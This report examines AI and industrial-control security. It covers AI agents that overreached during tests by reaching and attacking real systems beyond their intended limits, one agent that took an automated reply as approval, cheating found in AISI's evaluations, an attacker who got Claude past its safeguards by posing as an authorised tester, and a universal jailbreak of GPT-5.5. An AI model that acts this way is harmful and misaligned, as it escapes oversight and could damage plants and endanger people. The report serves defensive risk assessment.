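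Both sets of results can be correct, because they come from different tasks under different conditions. Astra looks safer than Sol in one setting and more dangerous in the other, so a plant operator cannot use a single overreach rate for a model in a risk assessment. A model may also behave differently when it detects a test. AISI calls this the main limitation of its simulation, and OpenAI acknowledges the same problem in its evaluations.

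### Whether the same could happen in a plant

None of these agents reached OT, and no publicly disclosed case of overreach appears to have done so by the start of December 2026. In November the computer scientist Stuart Russell said that such losses of control were so far "occurring in cyberspace" (Hindustan Times). Physical attacks on infrastructure took place in 2026, including disruption at water utilities in at least seven US states, but Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026) reports that nobody had publicly attributed any of them to AI. In a campaign against Mexican government bodies, Claude picked out a system connected to a water utility's controls as a target while a human attacker was directing it. Investigators found no evidence that the attacker compromised the operational systems, according to WaterWorld's *Cyberattackers used AI to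 map pathways into water utility OT systems*.

The lack of known cases is only mildly reassuring. AISI could reconstruct what its agents did because it had transcripts of every run, but a plant might have only a controller's log. If an agent sent a command through an engineer's open session, the log could show the command as the engineer's. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise operators to log AI systems under identities separate from those of people and other machines.

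Leo Simonovich, who runs Siemens Energy's industrial cybersecurity business, argues in POWER's *Minutes to Exploit—Months to Recover* that infrastructure operators should treat the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents as near-misses. He points out that the attacks were side effects of attempts to reach another goal. His company sells protection against such attacks, so he has an interest in the comparison. The comparison holds only to the extent that plants share the conditions behind the incidents.

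These cases share an important condition, a gap between what an agent is supposed to reach and what it can reach. Anthropic's models got past their intended limits through a configuration error. AISI had set the limits mainly in the instructions, while the network allowed much more. An engineer who runs an AI assistant on a laptop that is also logged in to SCADA creates the same gap, even if the assistant's task has nothing to do with hacking.

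Astra's treatment of the automated reply is also relevant to control rooms. Industrial software sends many routine messages, such as confirmations that a request has arrived. If an agent mistakes one for approval, it may go ahead while the operator believes the request is still awaiting a decision.

The delays in detection would matter far more in a plant, because damage there can happen within the hour: the water tank overflows 42 minutes after its outlet closes. AISI contained its incident within about an hour of discovering it, but the agents' activity had started three days earlier. The agents compromised Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July, and OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own side on 19 July.

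Other conditions were specific to the tests. The developers and AISI had asked the agents to break into computers, and had weakened or removed the safeguards that normally discourage this. An agent assigned to reduce alarms has no such instruction, and its safeguards have not been deliberately weakened. OpenAI reports that in realistic workplace settings Astra is significantly less likely than Sol to take destructive actions or get around controls. However, the AI security company Irregular built agents on publicly available models and found that they took offensive actions on their own, including disabling security defences. Irregular lists obstacles in the agent's environment as one contributing factor, and a plant's access controls and interlocks are such obstacles.

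The type of AI also matters. The model at Yokkaichi produces only valve settings, so it cannot invent an identity or look for another way into the network. It could still pursue its goal badly. If the engineers had rewarded it only for saving steam, for example, it might have learned to neglect the liquid level. But it could have done so only through the valves it already controlled, where rule-based limits and interlocks apply. The 2026 incidents are a much closer comparison for a language-model agent that can run programs and use an engineer's login.

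Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) explains that sending a command to an industrial controller is easy, but knowing which command will destroy the equipment takes years of industry experience. Lack of this knowledge has held back many would-be saboteurs. It offers less protection against overreach, because an agent trying to finish a task can cause damage by accident. An agent that tries one setting after another may not recognise a dangerous one, much as Claude did not foresee that its test would destroy Forescout's controller.

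The equipment may block a command. In a laboratory test by the consultancy Booz Allen, which Help Net Security describes, a local setting on the equipment blocked an AI model's attempt to start a motor remotely. When the models in that test met such obstacles, they often switched methods or found another route.

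## Attackers who use AI to look for industrial controls

An attacker outside a plant has to find a computer connected to the equipment, get into it and work out what the equipment does before sending a command. In 2026 investigators documented two campaigns in which attackers used AI for parts of this work. At a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, an AI model found a possible way into the control systems but could not log in. In the United States, unidentified attackers used AI-generated scripts to read and write data in Siemens controllers.

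### The intrusion in Monterrey

The evidence from Mexico is unusually detailed because the attacker's records were publicly accessible. Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic's Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026) reports that researchers at Gambit Security, an Israeli start-up, found them while looking online for traces of hacking. The records included long conversations between the attacker and Claude about breaking into Mexican government systems. The attacker stole 150 gigabytes of data, including documents related to 195 million taxpayer records.

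Gambit asked Dragos, an industrial cybersecurity company, to examine the intrusion at the utility, which provides water and drainage to the Monterrey metropolitan area. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* describes more than 350 artefacts from the attack, most of them malicious scripts that AI wrote.

The attacker got into the utility's office network in January 2026 and told Claude to gather intelligence across it. The attacker did not ask it to look for industrial systems and, according to Dragos, showed no meaningful knowledge of them. While cataloguing the network, Claude found a server that passed data between the plant and the office and ran a platform for monitoring and controlling industrial equipment. Claude identified the server as connected to critical infrastructure and recommended it as a priority target. Dragos says this took hours and would have taken a person mapping the network by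 hand considerably longer.

Claude then studied the vendor's documentation and ran two rounds of automated login attempts, all of which failed. SecurityWeek's *Claude AI Guided Hackers Toward OT Assets During Water Utility Intrusion* reports that the attacker moved on to stealing data elsewhere. Dragos found no evidence that the attacker had reached any control system or seen what the plant was doing.

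The attacker failed to get past the login and lost interest. The loss of interest was partly luck, since someone who had set out to disrupt the water supply would have had more reason to keep trying. It is also unclear whether a correct password would have been enough to let the attacker send commands to equipment. The platform offered control as well as monitoring, but the attacker might have needed further access first.

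The human attacker chose the overall aim, gave Claude its tasks and decided when to abandon the server. Claude planned much of the intrusion and did most of the technical work. It wrote tools, tested them and revised them when they failed. One program grew to 17,000 lines, although it drew on publicly known methods. Dragos estimates that Claude compressed days or weeks of development into hours. OpenAI's GPT models had a smaller role, processing the collected data and producing structured reports in Spanish. Cybersecurity Dive (2026) reports that Gambit found the attacker had compromised several of the campaign's victims by hand, without relying on AI.

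Dragos writes that Claude identified the industrial system "independently". Nobody had mentioned industrial equipment to the model, but its task included picking out valuable targets. This differs from the cases in which AI agents attacked real organisations during tests, because those agents went beyond what their users wanted. SecurityWeek describes Claude as first recommending the login attempts and then directing them, but this description does not make clear how closely the attacker supervised that step.

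### How Anthropic and OpenAI responded

The attacker presented the work as authorised security testing. Claude initially objected to instructions to delete logs, replying that legitimate testers document their actions and have no need to hide them. The attacker then changed approach and got past the safeguards, although Claude still refused some later requests.

Anthropic told reporters that it had investigated Gambit's claims, disrupted the activity and banned the accounts. It said it feeds examples of misuse back into Claude so the model can learn from them, and that Claude Opus 4.6, then one of its newest models, had built-in probes that can disrupt misuse. Gambit recovered the records in late February, weeks after the attempt on the utility, so these measures did not protect the plant during the attempt.

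OpenAI also banned the attacker's accounts, but said its tools had refused attempts to break its usage policies. This is hard to reconcile with Dragos' finding that GPT models processed the collected data, or with Gambit's claim that ChatGPT advised the attacker on moving through networks. OpenAI's models may have refused some requests and answered others that looked harmless on their own, though this is a guess. Both companies were responding to the campaign as a whole, before Dragos published anything about the utility. The utility did not immediately comment, according to the same press coverage.

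The attacker remains unidentified. Dragos found no overlap with any group it tracks, and Gambit doubts that a foreign government was involved.

### Scripts aimed at Siemens controllers

On 19 August 2026 the NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA warned in *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* that attackers were looking for Siemens controllers in the United States that were exposed to the internet or poorly protected. The attackers used AI to turn public information into working scripts, revised the scripts quickly and disguised them as ordinary monitoring software. They also read and wrote data in controllers' memory. The most heavily targeted sectors included energy, water, chemicals, manufacturing and food.

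The agencies present all of that as observed activity, which they call reconnaissance and capability development. They infer its purpose, judging that the attackers are "likely" studying their targets and refining their methods in order to disrupt critical infrastructure later. They also hedge on the purpose of the individual reads and writes, which they say are "potentially" for reconnaissance, testing or getting into position.

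The writes to the controllers' memory matter most. Reading that memory might tell an attacker that a water tank is half full and has a setpoint of 50%. Writing to it might change the setpoint to 95%, which would be an unauthorised command, or might change a value that has no effect on the tank. The agencies do not say which values the attackers changed, or whether the controllers were running a real process at the time. The campaign may already have produced unauthorised commands, but the published evidence is not enough to tell.

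The advisory reports no physical effects. It lists halted production, damaged equipment and safety incidents only as possible results of unauthorised access. *U.S. Agencies Warn of Hackers Actively Attacking Siemens S7 PLCs*, a summary from George Mason University's Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI, likewise describes mainly reconnaissance, development and testing "rather than confirmed destructive attacks". The agencies don't say how many controllers or companies were affected, or how they know that AI generated the scripts. The headline of TechRadar's *Hackers are using "evolved" capabilities in AI-generated malware* refers to attacks "at an unprecedented scale", but the advisory gives no figures for this claim.

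The agencies also do not name an attacker, but some of the press coverage does. Tom's Hardware's *US authorities say Siemens controllers used for water and other infrastructure* opens by saying that the agencies blamed Iranian hackers, then acknowledges that they did not specify where the attacks came from.

There are reasons to suspect Iran. ExecutiveGov's *NSA Issues Advisory on AI-Generated Attacks on Siemens PLCs* reports that US agencies separately warned in April about Iran-affiliated attackers who had targeted another manufacturer's controllers and in some cases changed project files and the data on operators' screens. The agencies later widened that warning to include Siemens equipment. But Siemens controllers are common across many industries, so a shared target is weak evidence of a shared attacker. The attacks on US water utilities the same summer don't settle the question either,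 because nobody has publicly attributed them to AI.

Two months later, on 22 October, the consultancy Ampyx Cyber's *Siemens S7 PLC Advisory AA26-231A* still described the activity as probing.

### Whether AI adds capability or speed

Dragos and the US agencies appear to disagree about how much AI helps attackers. Dragos concludes that current models "do not provide novel ICS or OT-specific capabilities". It warns that public discussion has amplified fear and hype about AI disrupting infrastructure on its own, and says it has not seen real attackers achieve this. The NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA write that AI is "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time required" to develop working scripts for attacking industrial systems.

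Dragos's claim is about whether AI lets attackers do something to a plant that no one could do before, while the agencies' claim is about how much skill and time an attacker needs to do what experts could already do. The table compares how far each campaign got.

| What an attacker has to do | Monterrey | Siemens campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Find a system connected to the equipment | Claude found one within hours, without a request to look for it | Attackers found exposed controllers |
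| Get into it | Every login attempt failed | Attackers got into poorly protected devices |
| Exchange data with a controller | Dragos found no evidence that the attacker did | AI-generated scripts read and wrote data |
| Know which command would cause serious damage | The attacker showed no such knowledge | The agencies infer that attackers are studying this |

AI clearly helped find the system in Monterrey and write the scripts in the Siemens campaign. A specialist could have done both without it. Neither campaign provides evidence that AI supplied the knowledge in the last row, which normally takes years of industry experience to gain.

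AI can increase the danger even if it only makes attackers faster. Dragos' *AI-Assisted Compromise of Mexican Water Utility with OT Implications* points out that far more attackers know how to break into office networks than into industrial ones, and that AI can now lead office-network attackers to industrial targets.

Suppose that 1,000 intruders get into the office networks of companies that run plants. If 20 of them recognise a plant system and try to enter it, and one attempt in 20 works, one intruder gets in. If AI points out such a system to 500 of them, and all 500 try to enter it with the same success rate, 25 get in. Newcomers would probably do worse than specialists, but even at one success in 100, five would get in. These numbers are invented, and getting in is not the same as causing damage, but the example shows how break-ins to plant systems could increase fivefold or more without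 any new method of attack.

Ari Ben Am of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, goes further than either Dragos or the agencies. He told Cybersecurity Dive that attackers "no longer need specialized operational technology and industrial control system knowledge". The Monterrey case supports this for finding a target and making a first attempt on it, but not for operating the equipment, because the attacker never got that far.

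In TechTarget's *OT attacks shift from recon to physical control, raising stakes*, Katell Thielemann, an analyst at Gartner, worries that anyone determined enough could feed public manuals and technical drawings into an AI model and learn how a control loop works. That seems plausible for standard equipment, but a particular plant may have been modified many times since its manual was written, and public documents won't show those changes.

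In the same article, Forrester analyst Paddy Harrington says organised criminals usually have little interest in causing physical harm, because they want money and hurting people is bad for business. If he is right, many intruders in office networks whom AI leads to a control system will ignore it or use it only for extortion. The Monterrey attacker fits this pattern and went back to stealing data after the logins failed. Harrington's reasoning applies less to political groups, which may want the disruption itself.

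The most capable attackers have less to learn from AI, though it could save them time, because they already have people who know what to look for. Help Net Security's *OT teams are losing the time advantage against industrial threat actors* (2026) summarises Dragos' review of 2025, which describes several state-aligned groups that were already collecting configuration and alarm files to learn how commands produce physical effects. Some teams specialised in gaining access and others in working on the industrial systems.

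Attackers who use AI can still make basic mistakes. Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes an AI-assisted campaign between April and June 2026 whose targets included municipal water utilities in Mexico and Ecuador. The attackers struggled to collect data and kept revising their scripts. They also left their own server exposed, which let researchers study how they worked. Unit 42 reports that they stole data but does not report any access to control systems. It is unclear whether they were the same people who attacked Monterrey.

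How much AI contributed remains unknown. The agencies give no figures to support "dramatically", and Dragos' comparison with manual work is an expert estimate, since nobody ran the same intrusion without AI. Dragos sells monitoring for industrial networks, so it benefits from advising companies to do more of it. Its warning against hype is more credible because it doesn't serve that business. Yet Dragos advertises the Monterrey report as the "first documented AI-assisted attack on an OT environment", but the attacker never got into that environment.

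Investigators are also more likely to discover AI use when attackers make mistakes. Gambit could read the attacker's conversations with Claude only because they were publicly accessible. A disciplined group running a model on its own computers would leave much less evidence, so the known cases may overrepresent careless attackers.

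## What AI models achieve against industrial test networks

Some questions that real intrusions leave open are easier to study on a test range, which is an isolated network where researchers can try out attacks and defences without endangering a working plant. The network may be simulated or built from real equipment.

### Repeating a known attack

In summer 2025 the US Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) used Claude Sonnet 4 to attack a detailed simulation of a water treatment plant. The researchers wanted to speed up adversary emulation, in which defenders copy a particular attacker or attack to find out what their defences miss. The defenders then fix the gaps and repeat the attack to check that the fixes work.

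Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure* describes a scaffold built by PNNL, software that turned plain-language requests into chains of actions and gave Claude ready-made tools for carrying them out. PNNL estimates that the reconstruction took three hours with this scaffold instead of several weeks. In one run a supplied tool failed, and Claude switched to another known technique that did the same job.

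People chose the target and the attack and wrote most of the tools, so the test measured how fast a model can carry out work that experts have already specified. The "several weeks" is PNNL's estimate of how long people would have taken. It is unclear whether the three hours include any time spent building the scaffold. Anthropic gives no success rate, but notes that Sonnet 4 is no longer one of its leading models.

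### AISI's Cooling Tower range

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gives models much less help. On its industrial range, Cooling Tower, a model has to complete a seven-step attack on a simulated industrial control system. AISI also runs a corporate range, The Last Ones, where the attack takes 32 steps through an office network. On both ranges, the model starts with access to the network and has to work out the rest of the attack on its own.

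| Published | Model | Cooling Tower (7 steps) | The Last Ones (32 steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | The newest of seven models released up to February 2026 | 1.2 to 1.4 steps on average, 3 at most | 9.8 steps on average for Claude Opus 4.6, 22 in the best single run |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Not completed | Completed in 3 of 10 attempts |
| Around the start of May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | Not completed | Completed in 2 of 10 attempts |
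| May 2026 | A newer version of Claude Mythos Preview | Completed in 3 of 10 attempts | Completed in 6 of 10 attempts |

The first row comes from *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, an AISI paper. Even the oldest model tested, GPT-4o from August 2024, completed an average of 1.7 steps of the corporate range, but only the most recent models reliably completed any steps on Cooling Tower.

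These low scores are weak evidence of how well the models could handle industrial equipment. AISI reports in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that Mythos Preview got stuck on the range's IT sections, and warns against concluding that the model is bad at attacking OT. GPT-5.5 failed for the same reason, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. At that point no model had completed the range, as Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* also reports.

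That changed within weeks, when a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview (a version saved at a different point in its development) completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. The newer checkpoint also completed the corporate range twice as many times as the earlier one, so better IT skills may explain much of the improvement, though it still had to carry out the industrial steps to finish Cooling Tower.

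Ten attempts are too few to give a precise success rate. With three completions, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 65%, assuming each attempt had the same independent chance of success. AISI capped each attempt at 100 million tokens, the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes. In the earlier paper, raising the cap from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59%, and AISI expects further gains beyond that. An attacker willing to pay for more computing could therefore do better.

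The May result seems to be the latest, as AISI had announced no newer one on its blog by late October 2026. In July, AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), assessed the Chinese model Kimi K3, but UK AISI / CAISI (2026) gives results only for the corporate range.

Several stronger models have come out since May. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports an average success rate of 100% for Astra in the company's own simulated network attacks, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Those attacks did not target industrial systems, but the results make it likely that current models would complete Cooling Tower more often than three times in ten.

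### Real controllers and a robotic arm

The consultancy Booz Allen tested models on real equipment in its isolated laboratory in Chantilly, Virginia. The laboratory imitates a factory, with hundreds of office and plant devices, working controllers, a SCADA platform, a motor drive and a robotic arm. Its network has separate office, intermediate and production zones.

Booz Allen tested two advanced models, which it declined to name, and published the results on 6 October 2026, according to the Greek outlet Infocom. Its staff gave the models the networks' boundaries and general directions, but no source code, engineering documents or advanced guidance on industrial systems. The models needed a person's approval before exploiting any weakness or doing anything with a physical effect.

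The models achieved all eight objectives Booz Allen set. In one run, they went from breaching the outer boundary to acting inside the control zone in just over 16 minutes. In the last test, they found the robotic arm, mapped its protective zones and limits of movement, and moved it.

The SCADA test is more worrying for a plant's operators than the moving arm. Help Net Security reports that one SCADA gateway already had logged-in connections to 14 devices, including every programmable controller the model had identified, so breaking into the gateway gave access to all of them. The model took over the control room's screens and found that it could also send commands to the controllers. With that access, an attacker could close the water tank's outlet while the display stayed at 50%.

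Some attempts failed before all eight objectives were achieved, so the success rate per attempt was below 100%. One controller, for instance, at first rejected a command to stop. Without a count of all the attempts, nobody can say how an attacker with only one chance would do.

The approvals also make the result harder to interpret. An attacker could approve every step in advance and might be faster than Booz Allen's staff. But the staff may have stopped actions that would have damaged the equipment and ended the run. It is unclear whether they refused any actions.

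The equipment's weak settings helped the models a great deal. The models mostly used default passwords and the devices' own protocols, as a skilled engineer could have done. In the Monterrey intrusion, login attempts failed because the utility had "decent password hygiene", according to Help Net Security. The comparison is loose because the models and equipment were different, but it suggests that results from a laboratory with default passwords will not apply to a plant that has changed them.

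Booz Allen calls the findings preliminary and says the consequences at a real site would depend on the site's design, equipment and engineering safeguards, and on the attacker's access. It also markets a product for countering AI-run attacks, so it has a commercial interest in showing that such attacks work.

### Plans that work in a simulator

Frenos, a US industrial cybersecurity company, tested whether models could plan an attack. It gave each model information about the target, the initial access, the actions it could take and the goal. The model had to arrange the actions into a sequence, and the researchers then checked in a simulation whether the plan would reach the goal.

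The study ran 16,980 tests on ten models. Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts* divides these into 13,884 individual decisions, 2,520 attempts at a complete plan and 576 simulated runs. The success rates in the headlines come only from the 2,520 plan attempts, an average of 252 per model.

Press accounts disagree about which models succeeded, and Key4biz's *L’AI pronta ad elaborare piani di attacco a reti elettriche e idriche* is clearer because it gives a fuller list. Frenos tested six frontier models, the most capable generation available, and they fell into two groups. Infobae's *Una investigación advierte que la IA puede planear ataques contra redes eléctricas* (2026) gives about 90% for three models and 17.9% to 31.9% for the three it calls the most advanced, which would mean that the strongest models did worse than less capable ones.

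| Models | Planning attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Three frontier models | 92.9%, 91.9% and 89.5% |
| The other three frontier models | 31.9%, 18.8% and 17.9% |
| The better of two non-US open-weight models | 36.2% |
| The better of two US open-weight models | 5.2% |

Open-weight models are ones that anyone can download and run on their own computers. All the percentages measure the same thing, so the lower ones don't come from applying a stricter "full success" standard to the models that scored about 90%.

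Frenos also distinguishes coverage, the share of attack paths that a model solved at least once, from consistency, the share of all its attempts that succeeded. A model that tries ten paths six times each and solves every path exactly once has 100% coverage but about 17% consistency (10 of 60 attempts). Such a model would still be useful to an attacker who could tell good plans from bad ones. Frenos could tell them apart because it had a simulator of the target, which an attacker may not have.

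It is unknown why three frontier models did so much worse than the other three, and outsiders can't investigate because Frenos hasn't named any of them. The weaker three may have been worse at planning or refused more often. Yeni Şafak unconvincingly attributes the gap between commercial and open-weight models to differences in safeguards. Weaker safeguards should make a model more willing to plan an attack, but most of the open-weight models' scores were low.

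According to the same article, the models sometimes left out critical steps or assumed access they did not have. Frenos stresses that the study does not show AI finding targets or carrying out attacks without human direction. A plan is only one part of an attack, and the models were given much of what an intruder would first have to discover. Infobae nonetheless treats a rate of almost nine in ten as a direct measure of the danger to a water or power company.

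Frenos sells simulated break-ins to the companies that run such plants. Frenos (2026), a press release from May, offered them a free one-day assessment against "Mythos-class" threats. The company's study supports the case for buying this product, and the company both designed the simulation and judged the plans. The figures may still be right, but an independent group would need the models' names and the test materials to check them.

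### Defenders, unfamiliar layouts and safety systems

AISI's ranges have no active defenders or defensive software, and a model faces no penalty for setting off an alert. A low success rate per attempt therefore understates what a model can achieve there by trying repeatedly. If failures have no consequences, a model that succeeds in three attempts out of ten will succeed at least once in five tries about 83% of the time. The same rate may overstate the threat to a defended plant, where the first failure might alert staff who then cut off the intruder's access.

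Booz Allen's test included firewalls, segmentation and security software on individual computers. These slowed the models down or flagged unusual activity, but the published accounts don't describe a defender acting on the warnings. The models became harder to detect once they used the equipment's own protocols and trusted connections.

More evidence on defences comes from office networks. In *AGENTCYBERRANGE*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026) built eight simulated company networks with 156 computers. Some of the computers were protected by security software or honeypots, which are decoy systems that reveal an intruder. The best of six AI systems, GPT-5.5 running in OpenAI's Codex, completed 31.7% of the tasks that began inside a network. The systems triggered honeypots and left warning signs, and their results varied from one run to the next, though some got past the defences on individual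 computers. Irregular found that Astra, despite its perfect average in simulated network attacks, did not succeed against fully hardened targets.

An undefended range may still be a fair model of some real plants, since many operators of essential services lack the staff and money to respond quickly, according to Infobae. A small water utility with nobody watching its network resembles AISI's range more closely than a national grid company does. Even a failed attack can cause trouble at such a utility, because industrial equipment may react badly to unexpected traffic or commands.

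Test ranges also make it easier for a model to find an attack path. UK AISI / CAISI point out that The Last Ones deliberately includes one, and a range with seven set steps must have one too. A real plant might have no usable route to the equipment, and a model could search for a long time without knowing that. Liu and colleagues found that GPT-5.5's success rate rose from 31.7% to 46.3% when they gave it more concrete hints. Booz Allen's models started with little more than the network boundaries, so their success is the strongest evidence that AI can map an unfamiliar industrial network, although the test covered only one laboratory, which used default passwords.

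It is much less clear whether a model can damage a process than whether it can reach one. A model that controls a robotic arm can move it, but wrecking a production line with the arm also takes knowledge of the process. On the water tank, a model might raise the setpoint to 95% and report success, though the switch at 90% will stop the pump before anything spills. A range's designers decide in advance what counts as reaching the goal, so the range may not test this knowledge at all.

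The largest gap in these results is separate safety systems. Neither AISI's summaries nor the accounts of the other three tests describe a model defeating a safety instrumented system. The closest case was in Booz Allen's laboratory, where a model identified a protective relay as critical to safety and worked out an untested plan that might have let it take control under the right conditions.

### How much the AI adds

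None of the four industrial tests had a control group of people doing the same work without AI, so the time savings are based on expert judgement, which varies. AISI's paper estimates that a human expert would need 14 hours for The Last Ones, while its report on Mythos Preview estimates 20.

RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* gave AI tools to half its participants and compared them with a control group of similar skill. The differences in completing any of three whole attack chains were generally not statistically significant. The AI may have added little, or the study may have been too small to detect a modest benefit. The study used models from 2025, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. Current models are considerably better at this work.

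AISI has tried to measure how fast models are improving by the length of task they can complete, counted in the time a human expert would need. In February 2026 it estimated that the length of task that the best models complete 80% of the time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then far exceeded that trend. The tasks are general cybersecurity problems, and only six would take an expert eight hours or more. AISI says the results do not show how models would perform against defended systems in the real world.

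A model can also complete a test without having the skill the test was designed to measure. In July 2026, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, a problem related to AI agents overreaching during tests. AISI did not state in its May post whether any of the Cooling Tower completions involved cheating.

Developers' safeguards can also keep the public from using abilities that a model shows on a range. When AISI and CAISI compared Kimi K3 with closed American models, they switched off the American models' system-level safeguards to measure their full ability. However, Digital Watch reports that AISI's experts got past GPT-5.5's safeguards with a universal jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that got the model to answer every malicious cyber query in the test. OpenAI later updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking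 the final version.

Users control the safeguards on open-weight models. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks in the joint assessment, and it completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts. AISI found that recent open-weight models perform about as well on cyber tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. If the same lag applied to Cooling Tower, an open-weight model would match Mythos Preview's three completions in ten attempts by about the end of 2026. Nobody appears to have published such a result yet.

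## What unauthorised commands have done to machinery and water systems

Test ranges measure how far a model can get into an industrial network, but they give little evidence of what would happen to the machinery afterwards. Real incidents give better evidence, although people carried out nearly all of those on record with no known help from AI. Many disrupted operations until staff regained control or ran the equipment by hand, but very few caused lasting damage that required equipment to be repaired or replaced.

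### Centrifuges that failed behind normal readings

Stuxnet, malware that security researchers discovered in 2010, is the best-known case of lasting damage. It targeted the Siemens controllers that ran gas centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's uranium enrichment plant. A centrifuge separates heavier from lighter uranium by spinning a rotor at very high speed, and it tolerates only small departures from its design conditions. Stuxnet strained the rotors by changing their speed, while the operators' screens kept showing normal values. Ralph Langner, a German control-systems specialist who analysed the code, found that one version recorded sensor readings during normal operation and played them back during the attack.

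The Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, estimated that Iran may have lost about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 centrifuges. In November 2010 Iran's president acknowledged that software had caused problems in a limited number of them.

Stuxnet also shows that access to a control system achieves little without knowledge of the process it controls. The security company Symantec counted around 100,000 infected computers by September 2010, but no other plant is known to have lost equipment. The malware acted only where it found the arrangement of motor drives its developers had targeted. They must have known in detail what equipment the plant had, how it was wired and what would wear it out. According to The New York Times, they also tested the malware on centrifuges of the same type.

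Iran replaced the broken machines and continued to enrich uranium. Langner argues that the developers avoided a sudden mass failure because it would have revealed the attack.

Stuxnet's code is well understood because several independent teams analysed it. The number of centrifuges it broke is less certain, because that number is inferred from inspectors' records of machines that Iran removed, and centrifuges of this design often failed without sabotage. NDTV's *Iran Dials Up Cyber Attack Pressure, Targets Supermarkets, Water Systems* states as fact that the United States and Israel developed Stuxnet. Most experts believe this, but neither government has formally acknowledged it.

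### A safety system that shut the plant down

In 2017, attackers targeted the safety instrumented system (SIS) at a petrochemical complex in Saudi Arabia. They gained access to a computer that engineers used to program the system's controllers and installed malware now called Triton.

The safety system shut down part of the plant in June and again in August. Staff treated the first shutdown as an ordinary fault, and investigators found the malware only after the second. FireEye, the security company that published the first detailed account, explained that the safety controllers ran the same program on several processors and checked that the processors matched. After the attackers' changes, they no longer matched, so the controllers went to their safe state and stopped the process.

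FireEye judged with moderate confidence that the attackers triggered the shutdown by accident while developing a way to cause physical damage. Its reasoning is fairly convincing, because the attackers already had access to the ordinary control system and could have stopped the plant from there. They had no need to touch the safety controllers unless they wanted to do something worse than shut it down.

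Reprogramming a safety controller would not have damaged anything by itself. On the water tank, disabling the 90% switch causes a spill only if somebody also closes the outlet or leaves the pump running. The attackers would have needed a second set of commands to push the process past its limits, and would have had to know which limits mattered. Nobody has published evidence that they had those commands or that knowledge.

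Even the first half took a lot of preparation. The attackers had to work out the manufacturer's unpublished, proprietary protocol, and FireEye thought they had probably practised on the same kind of controller. Press accounts date their first entry into the company's network to 2014. They also benefited from a mistake by plant staff, who had left a physical key switch on the controllers in the position that allows reprogramming.

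Investigators agree on the malware and the shutdowns, but the intent is inferred. In 2022 the US Department of Justice unsealed charges against an employee of a Russian government research institute, but the charges have not gone to trial.

### Two days without heating in Lviv

In January 2024, more than 600 apartment buildings in Lviv, in western Ukraine, lost heating for almost two days in freezing weather. Dragos, which analysed the attack with information from Ukraine's security service, reported that someone had sent commands to controllers at the municipal heating company. The controllers then took inaccurate measurements and the heating system malfunctioned. Dragos named the malware used in the attack FrostyGoop.

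The attackers needed much less knowledge than Stuxnet's developers. They had to know which values to change in one type of heating controller, and the controllers accepted the changes because their protocol did not check who sent a message. The attackers also changed the controllers' firmware, which left staff without their usual readings. Dragos thinks the attackers may have entered the network in April 2023, about nine months before the attack.

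No public account describes permanent damage to the heating equipment, but two days without heat in a Ukrainian January can endanger people who are old or ill. The company's engineers restored the heat by correcting the controllers' settings, and did not have to rebuild the boilers or pipes.

The loss of heating is well documented, but the technical account comes largely from Dragos and the Ukrainian authorities. Dragos found the malware in April 2024, three months after the attack, and did not attribute it to a known group.

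### Oldsmar, where there may have been no attacker

In February 2021 the sheriff of Pinellas County, Florida, announced that an intruder had tried to poison the water supply of Oldsmar, a small city near Tampa. An operator had reportedly watched the pointer move across his screen as the setpoint for sodium hydroxide rose from 100 to 11,100 parts per million. Treatment plants add small amounts of this chemical to make water less acidic, but it is caustic at high concentrations. The operator immediately changed the setpoint back.

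No contaminated water reached anyone in Oldsmar. Officials said the water would have taken at least a day to reach customers and that other checks would have caught the change first. The harm would therefore have been limited even if the operator had looked away for an hour. That left much more time to respond than in the case of the water tank that overflows after 42 minutes.

Two years later, Oldsmar's former city manager, Al Braithwaite, called the episode a "non-event" and said that an employee had probably made the change by mistake. The FBI said it could not confirm that a targeted intrusion had started the incident. Neither statement proves that the change was an error, but together they make Oldsmar poor evidence of what attackers can do.

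Even if an employee made the change, the case is still relevant because the system accepted a chemical dose 111 times the normal one. An AI agent with the same access could make the same mistake, and correcting it would also depend on someone noticing.

### Controllers in the United States, 2026

Two sets of attacks on US controllers in 2026 are easy to confuse. Federal agencies attribute the first to Iran but have not officially attributed the second, a wave of attacks on water utilities in late July.

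#### The campaign that agencies attribute to Iran

The main account of the first campaign is *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), an advisory that the FBI, CISA, NSA, EPA, DOE, CNMF and Treasury published in April and updated on 22 July. It describes disruption at government, water and energy sites since at least March. The attackers reached controllers exposed to the internet, at first mainly ones made by Rockwell Automation. The July update added equipment from Schneider Electric and Siemens.

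The attackers copied project files, which hold the program a controller runs, and then changed or deleted parts of them. They also falsified the data on operators' screens. According to the EPA, the effects that organisations reported included wiped configurations and tampering with sensors through software.

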